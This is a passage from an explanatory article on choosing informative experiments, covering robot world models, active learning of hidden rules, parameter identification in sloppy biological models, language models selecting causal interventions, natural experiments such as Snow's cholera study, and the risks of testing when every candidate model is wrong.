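They then replaced the recorded videos with videos that two world models had predicted, and the success rate fell below 1%. The predicted videos often showed plausible scenes, but the gripper looked flat or had its fingers in impossible positions. A gripper covers only a small part of the frame, so errors in it add little to the loss in ordinary video training.

Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty based on the inverse model. The penalty compares the movement inferred from each predicted frame with the movement inferred from the recorded frame and with the true action. On tasks that neither world model had trained on, it raised success to 47% for one and 52% for the other. This improvement relied on an inverse model trained on about 9,500 hours of labelled data. With 500 hours, the inverse model's success on recorded videos was only 1.7%.

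### Choosing actions to find a hidden rule

Some experiments need several steps, and the early ones may each be uninformative on their own. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. In one model, lateness persists into the next period, and in another it doesn't. Both models fit the planner's records, however long those records are. To separate them, the planner has to wait for a late delivery and then send another shipment by the same route in the next period.

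Their algorithm finds such experiments by running two candidate models side by side. It follows every action the recorded policy might take and every observation that might result, and checks whether the models give different probabilities for what comes next. If they never do, the record can't separate them, however long it is. Repeating the search with more actions allowed finds a shortest sequence that would separate them. For models with finitely many states, the search time grows in proportion to the number of state pairs.

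A simpler strategy is to choose the next action with the largest expected information gain, but it can fail. In one test problem, a player has to pull two different levers in the right order before the models' predictions differ. Neither pull has any expected gain alone, so the one-step strategy never found the sequence, while a search that looked three steps ahead did.

Random exploration is often good enough when the missing experiment is short. On four small test problems, it did about as well as designed experiments. Murjani and Patel then put the informative action at the end of a corridor of eight rooms, where random exploration reaches and tries it only about once in 256 attempts. Five designed runs multiplied the odds in favour of the right model by about 1,000, compared with about 1.15 on average for five random runs.

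Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared random and chosen actions in a simulated software project. Releasing features adds "debt", meaning shortcuts that cause trouble later, and the number of new bugs at each step is

debt / k, rounded down,

where k is unknown. If the debt never exceeds 3, for example, k = 4 and k = 5 both predict no new bugs, so no number of observations can tell them apart.

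With some other unknown quantities, this gave 108 candidate rules. A passive learner took random actions and crossed out every candidate that made a wrong prediction. An active learner crossed out candidates the same way but chose the action that split the remaining candidates most evenly. When actions tied, it preferred to release features, which built up debt.

The active learner identified the rule after 11.2 steps on average, and the passive learner took 14.7. More importantly, the passive learner did not identify two of the five hidden rules within its budget. Both rules had large values of k, whose effects appear only at levels of debt that random actions rarely reached.

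Five rules are a small sample, and the true rule was always among the 108 candidates. The preference for building up debt also came from researchers who knew why debt mattered. A learner without that hint might have needed to look several steps ahead.

An earlier experiment by Schwoebel and colleagues suggests that a more capable learner can't easily make up for uninformative actions. They asked three language models, with 7, 20 and 30 billion parameters, to infer the rules from random transitions. The rules they wrote predicted 43%, 43% and 33% of test cases correctly, respectively. A language model given the rules in words wrote a program that predicted every case correctly. Increasing the number of transitions from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, because random actions kept producing the same situations.

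### Five experiments for 48 constants

Systems biologists have argued about how much designed experiments can reveal about a model's constants. Gutenkunst and colleagues had suggested that many constants in sloppy models are very hard to determine even from excellent data. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues tested this in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* (2010), using the rat tumour cell model, in which each of the 48 rate constants had remained uncertain by more than a factor of 50.

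Researchers simulated 164,500 experiments, which combined different doses of the growth factors EGF and NGF with 100-fold increases or decreases in the amounts of up to three proteins. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter combinations to within 10%. They then repeatedly added the experiment that determined the most remaining combinations, and five experiments were enough to determine all 48 constants.

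Determining all 48 constants required experiments that complemented one another. Fisher information matrices from separate experiments add up, so a combination of constants that one experiment determines poorly becomes well determined if another experiment is sensitive to it. Even 20 experiments were not enough when they were chosen at random or for how informative each was on its own.

The enzymes in the model show why such extreme changes help. An enzyme of concentration E converts its target, of concentration S, at the rate

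k·E·S / (K + S).

When S is much smaller than K, the rate is roughly (k/K)·E·S, so the data determine only the ratio of k to K. With E = 1 and S = 1, the pair k = 10, K = 100 gives a rate of 0.0990, and k = 20, K = 200 gives 0.0995. At S = 1,000 the rates are 9.1 and 16.7. Greatly increasing the amount of the target protein therefore makes it possible to estimate k and K separately, which is hardly possible under ordinary conditions. Experiments that changed only the growth factor doses determined just 25 of the 48 constants.

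Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) replied in *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”* that part of the improvement came from a much larger effective number of data points. Apgar and colleagues had assumed that a laboratory could measure every protein over time with 10% error, but acknowledged that real laboratories usually measure only some of them. A later simulation of the five experiments used 7,000 data points, about 100 times as many as the original fit.

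Apgar and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix at the true values of the constants, which a real experimenter doesn't know. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* compared two design methods on a model with 12 parameters, several of them sloppy. The method that considered many plausible parameter sets reduced uncertainty more than the one that relied on the Fisher matrix at an unreliable best fit.

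The more serious objection concerns errors in the model. In *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, Andrew White, Mark Transtrum and others built a more detailed version of the model, with 70 parameters, to stand in for the real cell. This version explicitly represents how each enzyme binds to its target, which the formula above only approximates. They used it to simulate Apgar's five experiments, then fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

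If the simpler model had been adequate, the misfit χ² would have been about 7,000. It was never below 96,000, even though White and colleagues had chosen constants for which the formula was accurate to within 10% for every reaction. The simpler model could fit the original data because the details it left out didn't matter there, but some of them did matter in the five new experiments.

Apgar and colleagues stated that their conclusion depended on the model having the right structure, so the two results are compatible. Well-chosen experiments can determine the constants of a correct model, so sloppiness doesn't have to be permanent. But the experiments that best determine a model's constants are often unlike those that justified the model. White and colleagues suggest choosing experiments to improve a particular prediction instead, which may require only a few of the constants.

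Both sides of this dispute relied mainly on simulations, but biologists have also used experimental design in the laboratory. *Predicting network modules of cell cycle regulators using relative protein abundance statistics* describes how Dong and colleagues studied the biological clock of a bread mould by repeatedly choosing the most informative next experiment from a large set. Out of about 11,000 genes, they identified several that a key part of the clock controls directly. They also linked the clock to the cell's production of ribosomes, which make its proteins.

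### AI systems that choose interventions

Deliberate interventions are especially valuable when a hidden cause affects several variables. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) varied the strength of these causes in a simulation. As they reached full strength, the error of a model that predicts sequences rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the correct causal structure stayed at about 0.04. Adding data from interventions raised the score for recovering the causal links from 0 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

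Language models can now propose and run such experiments, but they often choose poor ones. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu and Peng, 2026) tested 13 models in 3,802 simulated investigations. The variables had uninformative names, so the models couldn't rely on what they had read. Liu and Peng attributed 94.5% of the mistakes to the choice of experiments rather than to the conclusions the models drew. Models did much better when given well-chosen evidence.

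One remedy is to have the language model estimate how probable each hypothesis is and use the formula for expected information gain to choose the experiment. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this on questions from three areas of biology. A model called Ibis0 assigned a probability to each hypothesis, and a program selected the experiment with the largest expected gain. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as one chosen by the best frontier model through prompting alone, though the two approaches were statistically tied in one of the three areas. The approaches used different models as well as different selection methods, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement.

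Another approach is to train a model to choose interventions. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to prefer the interventions that most improved a learner's predictions. On a simulated system with five variables, the learner's median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a method based on expected information gain. The trained model concentrated its interventions on the causes of variables with more than one cause, since a learner has to vary several inputs to find out how they combine.

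These results come from three to five runs per method, and the runs varied a lot. The system was also given the causal graph, so it had to learn only the strength and form of each effect. To rank its options, it tried four interventions in the simulator before officially carrying out one, and a laboratory would have to pay for all four.

### When nobody can run the experiment

Some informative experiments are impossible. Nobody can warm the Great Lakes by 4 °C and keep an unwarmed copy as a control. Others are dangerous, such as letting a robot drop a heavy object near a person to learn what happens, or too slow, such as growing a forest to see how it affects a river.

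A natural experiment can sometimes take the place of a deliberate one. In London's cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared houses supplied by two water companies whose pipes ran along the same streets. One company took its water from a sewage-polluted part of the Thames, and the other had recently moved its intake upstream. Early in the epidemic, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second. Neighbours breathed much the same air, so the miasma theory gave no reason to expect this difference.

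Unlike a real intervention, such comparisons depend on the assumption that nothing else important differed between the groups. Apgar and colleagues considered a similar shortcut for their cell model. The amounts of the proteins in the model naturally vary 100-fold or more between tissues, so measuring several cell types might replace some genetic manipulation. But they warn that the cell types may also differ in ways the model leaves out.

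### When every candidate is wrong

Choosing experiments by expected information gain assumes that one of the candidate models is right. If none is, an experiment designed to separate them can still produce strong evidence for one of them over the others.

Suppose the room really follows z′ = 0.9z + 0.5u, except that the machine reaches full power at u = 0.8 and higher settings add nothing. The old controller never used a higher setting while the room stayed within a degree of its target, so the log doesn't show this limit. An engineer who wants the two models' predictions to differ widely tries u = 2 at z = 1. The first model predicts 1.9 and the second predicts 1.2. The actual result is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3.

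With noise of 0.1, this reading makes the second model about 40 million times as likely as the first, although the first is exactly right at every setting up to 0.8. The engineer sees no sign of a problem, because the result is only one standard deviation from the second model's prediction. By looking for a setting where the models disagree, the engineer ended up at an extreme one where neither had been tested.

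More varied readings would expose the problem. If the engineer also gets 0.9 at u = 0 and 1.3 at u = 1, the second model still fits better than the first, but its χ² is 17 for three readings, when a correct model would typically have about 3. Comparing the candidates only with each other would miss this, so the engineer also has to check whether the better one fits acceptably. Hydrologists do this by setting limits for an acceptable fit before they run their models.

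This happened with real data on the survival of intestinal cells in mice after radiation. White and colleagues describe a six-parameter model of DNA repair that fitted 19 experiments reasonably well. It explained why a large dose followed by a small one had a different effect from the same doses in reverse order. The researchers chose nine more conditions to determine the parameters more precisely and repeated some of the measurements, which brought the total to 35 experiments. The model no longer fitted the data, and after refitting it could no longer predict the effect of reversing the doses.

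Gutenkunst and colleagues recommend using experimental design to make an important prediction more precise. To test the model's assumptions, they recommend checking a prediction that is already precise and easy to check. All the parameter sets that fit the data agree on the result, so the experiment has almost no expected information gain. But if the result contradicts the prediction, it counts against all of them at once.

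Researchers then need a new candidate, which the formula can't supply. In *Model Discovery Agent*, a language model writes candidate mechanisms as explicit models, and Bayesian design selects experiments to separate them. This makes it easier to add candidates, but the true mechanism may still be missing. The paper therefore states that success on a finite set of held-out tests does not establish that the system has identified the true causes.
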